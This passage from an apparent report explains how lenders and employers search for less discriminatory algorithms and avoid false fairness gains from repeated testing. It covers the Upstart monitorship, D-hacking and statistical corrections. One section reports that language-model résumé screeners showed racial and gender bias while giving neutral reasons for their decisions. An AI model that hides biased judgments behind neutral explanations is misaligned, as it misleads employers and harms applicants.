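|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 0.780 | 760 | 0.76 | 1.04 |
| A | Drops length of credit history | 0.777 | 780 | 0.79 | 1.03 |
| B | Keeps 22 of 40 features | 0.774 | 840 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| C | New hyperparameters | 0.779 | 812 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| D | Predicts money lost, not late payment | 0.765 | 870 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
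| E | New random seed | 0.781 | 770 | 0.77 | 1.05 |

Model D has the highest impact ratio but falls outside the tolerance. Model B is accurate enough but approves women only 0.88 times as often as men, a disparity the baseline doesn't have. Model C approves 90 protected-group applicants whom the baseline refused and refuses 38 whom the baseline approved. That net gain of 52 is too large to attribute to chance (z = 52 ÷ √128, or 4.6), and AUC falls by 0.001. Model E's net gain of 10, from 110 new approvals and 100 new refusals, could easily be due to chance (z = 0.7). The lender picks C.

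Because the lender makes 3,760 loans under every model, C also approves 52 fewer reference-group applicants. C's ratio of 0.83 is still below 0.90, so the lender runs another round. B is worth reconsidering in that round, because restoring one of its 18 dropped features might fix the ratio for women and keep most of the gain.

### Ways of generating candidates

Dropping one feature at a time is the simplest method. The developer removes a feature, retrains, records the accuracy and the impact ratio, and puts the feature back before removing the next. With 40 features this takes 40 retrainings. The method finds any single feature that adds a lot to the disparity and little to the accuracy, but it misses features whose effect shows only when they are removed together. If the lender's model uses both the length of an applicant's credit history and the age of the oldest account, removing either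 one changes little, because the other carries almost the same information.

Searching feature subsets can catch such pairs, but 40 features have more than a trillion possible subsets, so nobody can try them all. Relman Colfax used optimisation techniques to look for promising combinations when it examined Upstart's model, and retuned the hyperparameters for each one. A subset search only removes information, so it won't find the improvement a lender might get by adding data, such as rent payments, that describe people with short credit histories. In their paper on the duty to search, Black and colleagues would expect firms to collect extra features when the gain in accuracy covers the cost.

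Adding a disparity figure to each run of hyperparameter tuning would be "practically trivial", according to Black and colleagues, and the extra computing is modest for the fairly simple models common in lending and hiring. This finds models like C, which the developer would have trained anyway but discarded. It can't undo earlier decisions about the features, training records or target.

Changing the target variable, which is what the model predicts, can reduce disparity. Black and colleagues cite research on US tax audits in which models that predicted how much money an audit would bring in had a smaller disparate impact than models that predicted whether fraud had occurred. The researchers needed no new data. The invented lender's model D makes a similar switch. A borrower who falls 90 days behind and then catches up counts as a failure under the old target but costs the lender little under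 the new one. A model trained on a new target will usually look worse on the old one, so the tolerance tends to rule it out. Before discarding D, the lender should ask which target is closer to what it needs to know.

A developer can also retrain the same model with a new random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the records. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained standard models on public credit and housing data. After about 60 models, each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent, and for several combinations of data and model type the gains were tiny after fewer than ten. Reseeding takes little effort and needs no judgement about features, but it explores only the models that one training setup can produce, and its gains are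 the easiest to mistake for real ones.

Training with a fairness constraint builds the disparity into the training objective. An ordinary program adjusts the model to minimise prediction error, while a constrained one minimises:

prediction error + λ × disparity

The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight training gives to the disparity, with zero giving it none. Raising λ allows more error in exchange for a smaller disparity, so the developer can train a series of models with different values of λ and choose the one with the smallest disparity among those within the tolerance. In a variant called adversarial debiasing, a second model analyses the first model's disparities and feeds the result back into training.

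These methods directly optimize for a smaller gap, so they can find models that a developer would be unlikely to find by dropping features. But training requires each person's group, or an estimate of it, and many lenders fear that this is disparate treatment even if the finished model doesn't use group as an input. A constraint that holds on the training data can also fail on later applicants, which may be what happened to pymetrics.

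### What lenders and hiring vendors do

Most of the lending staff who described their methods to Black and colleagues relied mainly on dropping one feature at a time. A few described building thousands of candidates with different design choices and choosing the fairest one within a tolerance of 1% to 2%. For a model with 40 features, dropping one at a time produces only 40 alternatives, each of them the baseline model without one feature.

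Firms sort their models by risk and give the closest review to those that affect consumers most directly, such as models that approve and price loans. Staff also check features by hand. One regulator said lenders often keep green, yellow and red lists: green features have a clear link to creditworthiness, yellow ones need further analysis, and red ones are banned. Firms usually search for alternatives only after a model fails their own disparity test, so a lender with a trigger level of 0.80 may never look for a better model if its first one scores 0.81.

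Lenders searched mainly because examiners expected it. One lawyer said the firm documented its searches to "show we've done our homework", and worried more about an unpleasant examination than about a lawsuit. The CFPB's 2026 rule has presumably weakened that pressure, at least for lenders that answer mainly to the CFPB.

Hiring vendors, including pymetrics, have been more willing to account for disparity during training. In 2023, researchers at HireVue, which sells software for assessing recorded video interviews, published tests of two methods. One removed features that both widened group differences and weakened prediction. The other added a penalty for group differences to the training objective, much like the formula above. Both methods reduced group differences and kept the scores predictive, but the penalty worked better. HireVue's own staff did the research, which doesn't show how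 the company built any particular client's model.

### How much performance to give up

Firms in the interview study nearly always decided case by case how much performance loss to accept for a smaller disparity, and the business side had the final say. One interviewee called the question "the source of half of my misery in life". Fair lending staff would accept a small loss for a meaningfully smaller disparity, while the staff responsible for model performance often would not.

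Some modellers accepted no loss in predictive performance. An interviewee from outside the lenders said some would reject an alternative with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic (KS) of 0.49 if the baseline had a KS of 0.50. KS is the widest gap between the cumulative score distributions of borrowers who default and those who don't. Another interviewee said modellers would argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

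For the hypothetical lender, the choice of AUC tolerance matters more than any of the search methods. With no loss allowed, only E qualifies, and its ratio of 0.77 is probably due to chance. With a 1% tolerance, the lender picks C. With a 2% tolerance, the minimum AUC falls to 0.764 and D qualifies, with a ratio of 0.90. The lender would approve 10, 52 or 110 more protected-group applicants at tolerances of 0%, 1% and 2%, respectively.

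Critics of zero tolerance point out that models get worse as borrowers and the economy change, and that lenders commonly let performance slip by a few percent before they rebuild. One interviewee asked why a loss of 2.5% or 5% is acceptable in that case but not for reducing a disparity. Some lenders have accepted the argument. Relman Colfax describes institutions that reject an alternative only if KS deteriorates by more than a set amount, such as 5%, and says lenders might take that figure from their own rules for validating models. The comparison isn't exact, though, because lenders tolerate the decline partly because rebuilding is expensive, and a model that starts 5% worse will decline further from there.

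The law doesn't specify how much performance a company must give up to use a less discriminatory alternative. Some courts require an alternative to be "equally effective". The federal housing department rejected that wording in 2013 and asked only whether another practice could serve the same interest. According to Black and colleagues, past enforcement suggests that regulators once expected lenders to bear some cost. When the CFPB acted against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota over dealers' interest-rate markups, it listed three alternative policies, all of which would have reduced the companies' revenue. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion on employment law instead leans towards requiring equal effectiveness.

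### The Upstart monitorship

The fullest public record of a search for less discriminatory models concerns Upstart, an online platform whose model uses applicants' education and credit records to approve and price loans for partner banks and investors. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to have Relman Colfax test the model. The agreement was to run for two years from Relman Colfax's first periodic report (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The CFPB had separately required Upstart to research less discriminatory models as a condition of the no-action letter it gave the company.

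Before any testing began, Upstart changed its model to group colleges by their graduates' incomes instead of their students' average admission test scores. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group had the same average as the rest.

The monitor's trigger was a statistically significant impact ratio below 0.90. It chose 0.90 over 0.80 because a developer can adjust an automated model and predict the effect, which is much harder with a conventional hiring test. Of the groups it tested, only Black applicants had a ratio below 0.90, in the first quarter of 2021 and again in later data. The monitor then searched combinations of the model's existing features. Black and colleagues write that it tried every possible subset, but the monitor describes a targeted search through a large number of them.

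Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) discusses the tolerance at length. Upstart judged models by a confidential error measure that combined the risks of default and early repayment. To calculate it, Upstart split its loan records into equal parts, trained on all but one, measured the error on the part left out, and repeated this until it had tested on every part. The errors differed from part to part, so their average was uncertain. Using five parts, the monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points. On new data from the same population, the average would fall within 10 points of the reported figure about 68% of the time, and within 20 points about 95% of the time.

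The monitor called this range the uncertainty interval and used the narrower, 68% version as the tolerance. By deploying its model, Upstart had accepted that the error might fall anywhere in that range. The monitor reasoned that a court would probably find that an alternative likely to perform within the same range served the business as well. It focused on two alternatives:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
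|---|---|---|
| Average error compared with the baseline | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Within the 10-point tolerance | Yes | No |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 0.90 or above |
| Applicants accepting loan offers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Partners' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit estimates assume that the baseline predicts every borrower correctly, so any model that disagrees with it looks worse. Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the baseline did, which eased the concern that it would lend to people who couldn't repay. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced its baseline before the monitor finished the analysis. The monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future versions.

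To check whether small differences in error persist, the monitor trained a simplified baseline and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019 it was only 0.4 points worse, and it did better than the baseline on two of five portions of the data. This weakly supports the monitor's view that a gap of a few points may not matter in use. The evidence is weak because the monitor had used data up to 2021 to decide which features to drop, so information from the test period indirectly influenced the alternative.

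Upstart refused to adopt the tolerance, arguing that the two models' errors should be compared on the same data. Suppose the baseline's errors on three portions of the data are 480, 500 and 520, and an alternative's are 485, 505 and 525. The alternative's average error is well within the baseline's range, but the alternative is worse on every portion, so Upstart would conclude that the baseline is better. Upstart added that its capital comes from investors who care a great deal about accuracy, so a loss of accuracy that a bank could absorb might damage Upstart's business.

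Upstart is right that the paired comparison is the better way to tell which model is more accurate. The monitor replied that a difference can be statistically real and still too small to matter. But the uncertainty interval is also a poor measure of what matters, because its width depends on how the lender tests. The monitor estimated an interval of about 5 points with the 15 or more test portions Upstart normally used, and Model 2 would only just have fallen within it. A tolerance based on money lost would better measure whether a difference matters.

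Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) left unresolved a disagreement over whether an alternative model must perform as well as the baseline. The monitor warned that alternatives usually score slightly lower because the baseline is optimised for the measure used to compare them. It said a firm that requires equal performance will rarely adopt an alternative, and its testing risks becoming "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor didn't verify this.

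Upstart accepted nearly everything else, including the 0.90 trigger, a disparity test before every model update, and a search for alternatives whenever the test finds a statistically significant disparity with a ratio below the trigger. It also planned to use adversarial debiasing, but only where the ratio fell below 0.80 or the model overpredicted default for a protected group, because of operating costs. The monitor wanted it used wherever the ratio fell below 0.90. In announcing the outcome, Upstart (2024) joined the two organisations in warning of the risk of AI-driven bias in consumer lending.

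### Reducing disparities for several groups

A lender that rejects any candidate model that harms a group may be unable to change its model. Relman Colfax gives the example of a candidate that raises the impact ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. With a large sample, the drop for women could be statistically significant, and a strict rule would then block the candidate.

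The monitor solved this by using the trigger level as a floor. A candidate may lower a group's ratio as long as the ratio stays at 0.90 or above, so this one passes. A candidate may not push a group from 0.91 to 0.89, or significantly worsen the position of a group already below 0.90. It also may not be meaningfully less accurate for another group. These rules removed model B from the invented lender's list. Their drawback is that every extra group gives the developer another reason to reject a candidate. Here, protected-group applicants lose the 28 additional loans they would have received under B rather than C.

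If several candidates pass, the monitor would consider the total shortfall, which is the number of additional approvals protected groups would have had at the reference group's rate. Suppose another lender approves 50% of its reference group and has 2,000 Black and 1,000 Hispanic applicants. One candidate has a ratio of 0.85 for Black applicants and 0.82 for Hispanic applicants, and another has the reverse. The shortfalls are 240 and 255, so the lender picks the first candidate. The calculation counts every applicant equally, so it favours the larger group when the gains in ratio are similar.

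### The case for a legal duty to search

In a lawsuit, the plaintiff usually has to produce the less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues argue that a company should have to show, in justifying its model, that it made a reasonable search for one before deployment. The company has the data and staff and already builds many versions of the model, while a rejected applicant has none of these. Even with the company's cooperation, the Upstart monitor took most of two years to find an alternative, and by then the model was obsolete.

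Under their proposal, a company would need to have a way to obtain or infer group data, test routinely for disparities before and after launch, follow a search procedure that records why the search ended, and set a rule for when to adopt what it finds. The more severe the disparity, the more the company should spend. Money already spent on a model wouldn't excuse keeping it. If the company had found a better model and rejected it, a plaintiff could use that as evidence.

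In 2013 the federal housing department left plaintiffs with the burden of proving that an alternative exists, because this "does not require either party to prove a negative". A duty of reasonable search partly avoids the problem, since the company would have to show its efforts rather than prove that no alternative exists. Sceptics quoted by Hays and colleagues reply that nobody has set a limit on the effort, and one more retraining might always turn up something better. Hays and colleagues propose a statistical rule for when to stop retraining, though it can't determine whether the company should have collected different data.

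Another objection is that choosing a model for its effect on racial groups is itself discrimination, especially since the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious college admissions in 2023. Black and colleagues answer that the Court condemned the use of race in decisions about individuals, and that comparing models involves no decision about any applicant. They also note that the constitutional clause in that case doesn't apply directly to private companies. They concede that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. Their answer is weaker now than it was in 2024 because the Office of Legal Counsel has taken a stricter view of race-neutral action.

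The current rules may discourage companies from looking for alternative models. If a rejected alternative can become evidence against a firm, a cautious lawyer may advise it not to search. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's risk. If the law required a search, firms would no longer benefit from not knowing about alternatives, but they might run a token search and file the paperwork, as the Upstart monitor feared.

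*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* reported in 2024 that various federal and state regulators had told firms to search for less discriminatory algorithms. The CFPB has since reversed its position, so any duty to search is now more likely to come from states or courts.

### When the screener is a prompted language model

Some employers screen applicants by giving a language model the job description, a résumé and written instructions, called a prompt. The employer doesn't train the model or choose its features, so most of the methods for generating candidate models don't apply. Each edit to the prompt or switch to a new model is an iteration.

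Researchers usually test these screeners with matched résumés, which are identical except for cues such as the applicant's name. Comparing the results isolates the model's response to the cue. It doesn't give the impact ratio among real applicants, whose résumés also differ in experience and education, so an employer needs to measure that ratio separately.

Editing the prompt to tell a model not to discriminate may not prevent bias in realistic settings. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four such instructions, and the models showed little bias in simple tests. When the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points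 appeared. These consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, though the models gave neutral reasons for their decisions. An employer that tests a shortened prompt may therefore approve a screening model that is biased in use.

Some prompt edits barely change the measured disparity. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested whether telling models to use the full range of scores had exaggerated the disparities it found. When the instruction was removed and four smaller models rescored 4,100 résumés, the average disparity fell only from 0.067 to 0.064. Telling the models to give identical candidates identical scores brought it to 0.061. The groups that did best and worst stayed largely the same.

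The effect of an edit can also depend on the model. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five language models, acting as either a regular recruiter or a senior hiring expert, to estimate a salary. The male version got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1% to 3%. Changing the role widened the gap in some models and narrowed it in others. The versions also differed in wording, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women, which accounted for part of the gap. These results favour men, while Karvonen and Marks's favour women, so testing one kind of output gives little information about another.

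A prompt edit can change how many people the model selects as well as whom it prefers. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) varied the acceptance rate stated in the prompt by model, to keep each model from accepting or rejecting too many applicants. One admissions prompt gave a rate of 1%, and the version for another model gave 10%. An employer that compares two prompts that select different shares of applicants makes the same mistake as a lender that keeps a cut-off of 620 after the scores have shifted. It can avoid this by asking the model for a score instead of a yes or no, ranking the applicants and comparing the same number from the top under each prompt. The permitted answers can also affect the comparison. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), allowing models to decline to choose between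 equally qualified candidates changed the groups' relative selection rates.

Language models can also give different answers to the same request, even at settings meant to prevent it, so *Bias in the Tails* (2026) ran every résumé twice. An employer should do the same with its baseline prompt before editing anything. If 40 of 2,000 decisions change between two identical runs, 45 changes after an edit are almost no evidence that the edit had an effect.

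When the provider releases a new model, the earlier results no longer apply. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes a suitable test for comparing models. Researchers gave the same prompt to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, so that any difference came from the model. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* found that GPT-5 selected equally qualified candidates at nearly the same rate across groups, while some other models favoured minority candidates.

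Removing names doesn't solve the problem because models can infer race from a college affiliation, as Karvonen and Marks found. They had more success when they located the patterns of activity inside the model that differed between groups and shifted each one to a neutral midpoint whenever the model read a résumé. The gaps between groups usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5, though some models lost a little general ability. This method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer using a closed model can only edit the prompt, change the information it gives the model or switch to another model.

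## False improvements from repeated testing, and when to stop

Each new candidate model, whether it comes from a dropped feature, a new random seed or an edited prompt, may show a smaller disparity because it has improved or only by chance. Measured selection rates contain sampling error, so a developer who keeps the model with the smallest measured disparity tends to keep one whose error is favourable. The disparity among future applicants will then usually be larger than the one the developer reported.

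### Why the best result is usually too good

Suppose the lender tries 100 candidates that all have the same true selection rates as its baseline, 50% for the reference group and 38% for the protected group, a gap of 12 points. It measures each candidate on a separate sample of 6,000 reference-group and 2,000 protected-group applicants. The standard error of each measured gap is √(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 6,000 + 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 2,000), or 1.26 points. The smallest of 100 such measurements is typically 2.5 standard errors below the true gap, or about 8.8 points. If the reference group's measured rate is 50%, the impact ratio is 0.82. The lender would report that this candidate had cleared the four-fifths threshold, although it is no better than the baseline.

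| Candidates tried | Typical smallest gap (points) | Impact ratio | Chance that at least one shows a gap of 10 points or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 0.76 | 6% |
| 10 | 10.1 | 0.80 | 44% |
| 100 | 8.8 | 0.82 | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 0.84 | Over 99% |

A candidate is most likely to win when its measurement is unusually favourable, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. As *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains, an ordinary 95% confidence interval around the winner therefore contains the true value less than 95% of the time.

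Candidate models do differ in their true gaps, so part of a measured improvement is usually real. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 1 point and the measurement error is 1.26 points, only about 40% of the winner's apparent advantage over the average candidate is real. If the error is 0.6 points, about three-quarters is real.

### When every candidate shares one test set

In practice the lender scores every candidate on the same 8,000 applicants, so the candidates share much of their sampling error. If the 2,000 protected-group applicants happen to be stronger than usual, the baseline and every candidate approve more of them, and the comparison between models barely changes. Only the applicants on whom two models disagree can make one look better than the other. Suppose any two candidates disagree on a tenth of each group. The smallest of 100 measured gaps is then about 10.6 points,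 an impact ratio of 0.79, and the false gain is 1.4 points instead of 3.2.

Reusing a test set does more harm when the developer builds each candidate on the results of the last. Suppose a developer makes 20 small changes, each of which alters 2% of decisions in each group and has no true effect on the gap. Testing each change separately and keeping the best one typically produces a false gain of 0.7 points. If the developer instead starts each iteration from the previous winner, keeping every change that appears to narrow the gap, the false gain is about 3 points.

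*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports that when someone tests k independently chosen models on n records, the error grows roughly with √(log k ÷ n). Combining models based on earlier results can raise the error to about √(k ÷ n), which is nearly five times as much for 100 models.

"Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse" (Mania et al., 2019) suggests that the worst case for repeated testing is uncommon. The paper compared 66 image-recognition models on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. The paper calculates that this similarity lets researchers test about four times as many models on the same images before the results become unreliable. It also cites a study that retested old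 models on newly collected images. Accuracy fell, but the models that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones.

This is only mildly reassuring for disparity testing. The ImageNet test set had 50,000 images, so the standard error of an accuracy figure was about 0.2 points. The lender's gap has a standard error more than six times as large, because it depends mostly on 2,000 people.

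### The D-hacking experiments

Black, Gillis and Hall, in *D-Hacking* (2024), named the problem after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. In their main experiment, they used 2,754 mortgage applications from Boston and compared the selection rates of men and women. For each of ten random splits of the data, they trained four types of model with a constraint meant to shrink the gap, using 80% of the applications for training and the remaining 20%, about 550, for testing.

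| Model type | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on logistic regression's best split |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.61% | 12.79% |
| Logistic regression | 20.08% | 6.74% |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 9.47% | 10.92% |
| Support vector machine | 9.01% | 8.40% |

Logistic regression had about twice the average gap of any other model, yet on one split its gap was the smallest of the four. A developer using only that split would have picked the model with the largest average gap as the fairest. The same thing happened with German Credit, a data set of 1,000 loan applicants, where logistic regression had the largest average gap (9.22%) but a gap of 0.80% on its best split. It also happened with neural networks on the Boston data, where the network with the largest average gap (10.78%) had a gap of 0.69% on its best split.

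The researchers retrained the models for every split, so these swings combine sampling error in the test data with real differences between the trained models. They also deliberately chose the most misleading split. The experiment shows that a single split can reverse the ranking of models, but not how often this misleads developers in practice.

A second experiment examined distribution shift, a difference between the data a developer uses and the people the model later decides about. The researchers trained and tested models on applications from Suffolk County, which contains Boston, and then applied them to a more rural part of the area. They did the same with census data on incomes, moving from California to Tennessee.

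| Model type | Suffolk County | More rural area | California | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.81% | 12.07% | 7.83% | 10.22% |
| Logistic regression | 8.69% | 30.63% | 3.52% | 9.66% |
| Random forest | 1.02% | 5.94% | 8.81% | 12.74% |
| Support vector machine | 1.12% | 2.68% | 3.26% | 11.48% |

All eight gaps widened, and in both cases the model with the smallest gap in development no longer had the smallest gap after the move. A larger test set would not have prevented this. The California test set had nearly 10,000 people, so sampling error was small, but they came from a different population than the one the models were moved to. Checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, since logistic regression's accuracy on the mortgage data rose from 81.89% to 91.82% as its gap more than tripled. Black, Gillis and Hall also cite research in which moving a model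 between states sometimes improved its fairness and sometimes worsened it.

Most D-hacking is probably accidental, but a firm that doesn't want to pay for a proper search, or to give up any accuracy, could retrain on different splits until one showed a small disparity and report only that one. Black, Gillis and Hall argue that a firm claiming a small disparity should have to show that it isn't due to chance, as courts expect of plaintiffs who claim a large one.

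### Safeguards, in order of use

Repeated splits are the easiest safeguard, and the developer can use them from the first iteration. For each candidate, the developer splits the data at random several times, retrains each time, and checks the average gap and its spread. Ten splits were enough to reveal the problem with logistic regression on the Boston data. But this method tests the training procedure more than the particular model the lender will use. Because the splits reuse the same people, ten splits also provide less information than ten fresh samples.

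*The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes a more thorough version. The developer redraws the whole data set at random, allowing repeats, and splits it into training and validation parts. The developer then redraws the training part many times, each time fitting a model that meets the required level of fairness and measuring its fairness and accuracy on the validation part. The results show how the two vary together. To choose a compromise, the developer can use a score that treats falling short of the required fairness differently from exceeding it.

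The developer can also keep a held-back set out of training and model selection and use it once, on the final choice. If the lender held back half of its 8,000 applicants, the 95% interval around the final gap would widen from about 2.5 points on either side to 3.5. It can avoid this by using the next applications that arrive instead. The hard part is using the set only once. If the chosen model shows a gap of 8.8 points in development and 11.5 on the held-back set, the lender should report 11.5. If it tries the runner-up on the same applicants instead, the held-back set becomes part of the selection process, and the lender needs a new one.

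*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives an algorithm for safely reusing a held-back set to check many models, even when earlier results influenced the choice of later ones. Such methods add noise to the results, so the developer learns less about the particular people in the set. With only 2,000 people in the protected group, the noise could easily hide the improvements the lender is looking for, and collecting data on new applicants is simpler.

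If fresh data are scarce, the developer can widen the confidence interval to allow for the selection. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes a standard method, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. In the example of 100 identical candidates, the ordinary 95% interval around the best gap runs from 6.4 to 11.3 points and misses the true value of 12. The correction lowers the permitted error rate for each interval to 0.05%, which widens the interval to between 4.4 and 13.2 points, so it includes 12. The method works even when the candidates' errors are related, as they are on a shared test set.

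The Bonferroni correction makes the interval wider than necessary if most candidates are far behind the best one. Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction starts with a wide interval around every candidate and narrows them all together. Once a candidate is too far behind to be a likely winner, its interval stops narrowing, and the permitted error goes to the close competitors. If only five of the lender's 100 candidates were close, the interval would extend about 3.3 points either side of the best gap instead of 4.4. If one candidate were far ahead of the rest, the interval would be almost as narrow as an uncorrected one.

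Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, get shorter intervals than existing methods by adding some randomness to the choice of winner. This means the developer may not pick the candidate with the best measurement, but the researchers report that selection quality is close to that of always taking the top scorers.

These corrections suit a list of candidates that the developer fixed before seeing any results. They don't fully protect a developer who designs each candidate in response to the last one, because they account for the models tried but not for others the developer might have tried if the results had been different. In that case, the developer still needs a held-back set.

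None of these steps detects distribution shift, because they all draw on one population. The lender can check for it by scoring its most recent applicants and measuring the gap separately for each state or sales channel. Black, Gillis and Hall suggest that vendors give their customers a simple tool for testing the model on their own applicants. They also support "discrimination stress testing", in which a regulator applies the model to a population the firm has not seen. The regulator would have to change the population regularly, since developers can overfit even to a hidden test set if they get enough results from it.

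The developer's plan, written before the first iteration, should also specify the number of splits and the held-back set, and require a log of every model tried. A reader who knows that the lender tested 100 candidates can discount the best result accordingly. A plan is weaker protection here than in a laboratory experiment, because the lender already has its historical data and could run the analysis before registering the plan.

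A log of models also doesn't record choices about measurement, such as whom to count. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) reports that such choices can give the same model vastly different fairness scores, using the prediction of public health insurance coverage as its example. It recommends calculating the score under every reasonable combination of choices and showing the whole range, so that nobody can report only the most flattering score.

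### Testing whether a better model exists

A developer may also need to know whether any model could reduce the disparity without losing accuracy. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, propose a test that avoids the winner's curse by finding the alternative on one part of the data and judging it on another:

1. Split the data at random, for instance in half.
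2. Use one half to find a promising alternative to the current model, by any search method.
3. On the other half, test whether the alternative is more accurate for each group and has a smaller disparity. The test gives a p-value for each of these three claims, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if the claim were false. Keep the largest of the three.
4. Repeat with new random splits and take the median of the p-values.
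5. Conclude that an improvement exists if the median is below half the usual threshold, so 2.5% instead of 5%.

Keeping the largest p-value means the alternative must succeed on all three counts. The median prevents one lucky split from deciding the result, and the stricter threshold compensates for combining several splits. The developer chooses the definitions of accuracy and disparity and can impose limits on the alternative, such as requiring it to make exactly 3,760 loans.

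Auerbach and colleagues tried the test on a hospital algorithm that enrolled the top 3% of patients by risk score in a care programme. The data covered 43,202 white and 5,582 Black patients. Because the programme was meant for the sickest patients, they measured accuracy by the average number of chronic illnesses among those enrolled. They measured disparity by the difference in that average between the groups. In one of five splits, the hospital's algorithm enrolled Black patients with 6.37 chronic illnesses on average and white patients with 5.14, so Black patients had to be sicker to get in. The alternative raised these averages to 7.37 and 7.22, cutting the difference from 1.23 to 0.15. The median p-value was below 0.001.

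They then tested larger claims and could still conclude that the disparity could be cut by 68% without losing accuracy for either group. The hospital's algorithm predicted health costs, while the alternative predicted illness. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from a better target, and a search that only retrained the old model with new random seeds might have missed it.

A negative result is harder to interpret, because there may be no better model or the search in step 2 may have been too weak to find one. A lender that ran a poor search and then cited a negative result as proof that its disparity was necessary would be misusing the test. The hospital also had health records for all its patients, whereas a lender has repayment records only for people it approved. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a version of the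 test for such incomplete records.

### Judging a past search on later data

Once a lender has used a model for a year, a rejected applicant's lawyer may be able to study that year's decisions, which nobody had during development. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, by Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas, explains why these data are a poor basis for deciding whether the lender searched properly for a less discriminatory model.

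Someone who already has the data can nearly always find a rule that looks better on it. For example, a rule could approve exactly the people in the development data who repaid, and approve the same share of each group in the later data. It would have perfect accuracy on the first data set and no disparity on the second, and it would be useless for the next applicant. No court would accept such a rule, but a complex model can fit past records almost as closely without looking absurd.

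Comparisons made in good faith can also mislead. Suppose the lender has two candidates with the same accuracy and the same gap in development, and picks one at random. A year later, the rejected candidate has a gap 2 points smaller on the real applicants, which the lender could not have known in advance. A plaintiff who searches the later data for such a model is doing a form of D-hacking in reverse.

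Researchers tested how often a good-faith search passes over the best model. They trained 10,000 versions of each model on Adult, a census data set used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They simulated a developer who draws up to 100 of these versions and keeps the one with the smallest gap between groups on an evaluation set. On new data, the chosen model's gap was 0.6 to 4.5 points smaller than the average candidate's, depending on the type of model and how they varied it. But the chosen model was the best of those considered in only 30% to 73% of trials. On the much smaller German Credit data, the search found no significant improvement and picked the best model 0.4% to 1.8% of the time, compared with 1% for choosing one of 100 models at random.

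Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas conclude that the law shouldn't punish a firm merely for having considered and rejected a model that later proved less discriminatory. They would define a less discriminatory algorithm by how a reasonable developer would expect it to perform on new people. They would use only the data a firm had during development to decide whether it did something wrong, but all available data to decide which model it should use from now on.

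This protects careful firms, but it could also protect a firm that developed its model on unrepresentative data, where every candidate model looked fine. The paper leaves room for a plaintiff to challenge the development data directly, and data on later applicants is good evidence for such a challenge. If a lender's own log shows that a rejected candidate model had a clearly smaller gap at the time, the lender can't claim that the gap was visible only in hindsight.

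### When to stop retraining

As a developer tests more candidate models, real gains shrink and false ones grow, so the developer needs a stopping rule. Hays and colleagues derive one for a developer who repeatedly retrains a model with random variations and keeps the version with the smallest gap. Retraining again is worthwhile only if the expected reduction in the gap is worth more than the cost. For example, if a new model costs $50 and a lender values each point of reduction at $500, the lender should stop once the expected reduction falls below 0.1 points ($50/$500).

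The expected gain is a product of two numbers:

expected gain = chance that the next model beats the best so far × average improvement if it does

The developer knows neither number but can set an upper bound on each. If the best gap so far is u, the improvement can't exceed u, because the rule's target is a gap of zero.

To find the ceiling on the chance, we can rank all the models the training procedure could produce from best (0) to worst (1). Each new model is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, so if the best model so far is at V, the next one has a chance V of beating it.

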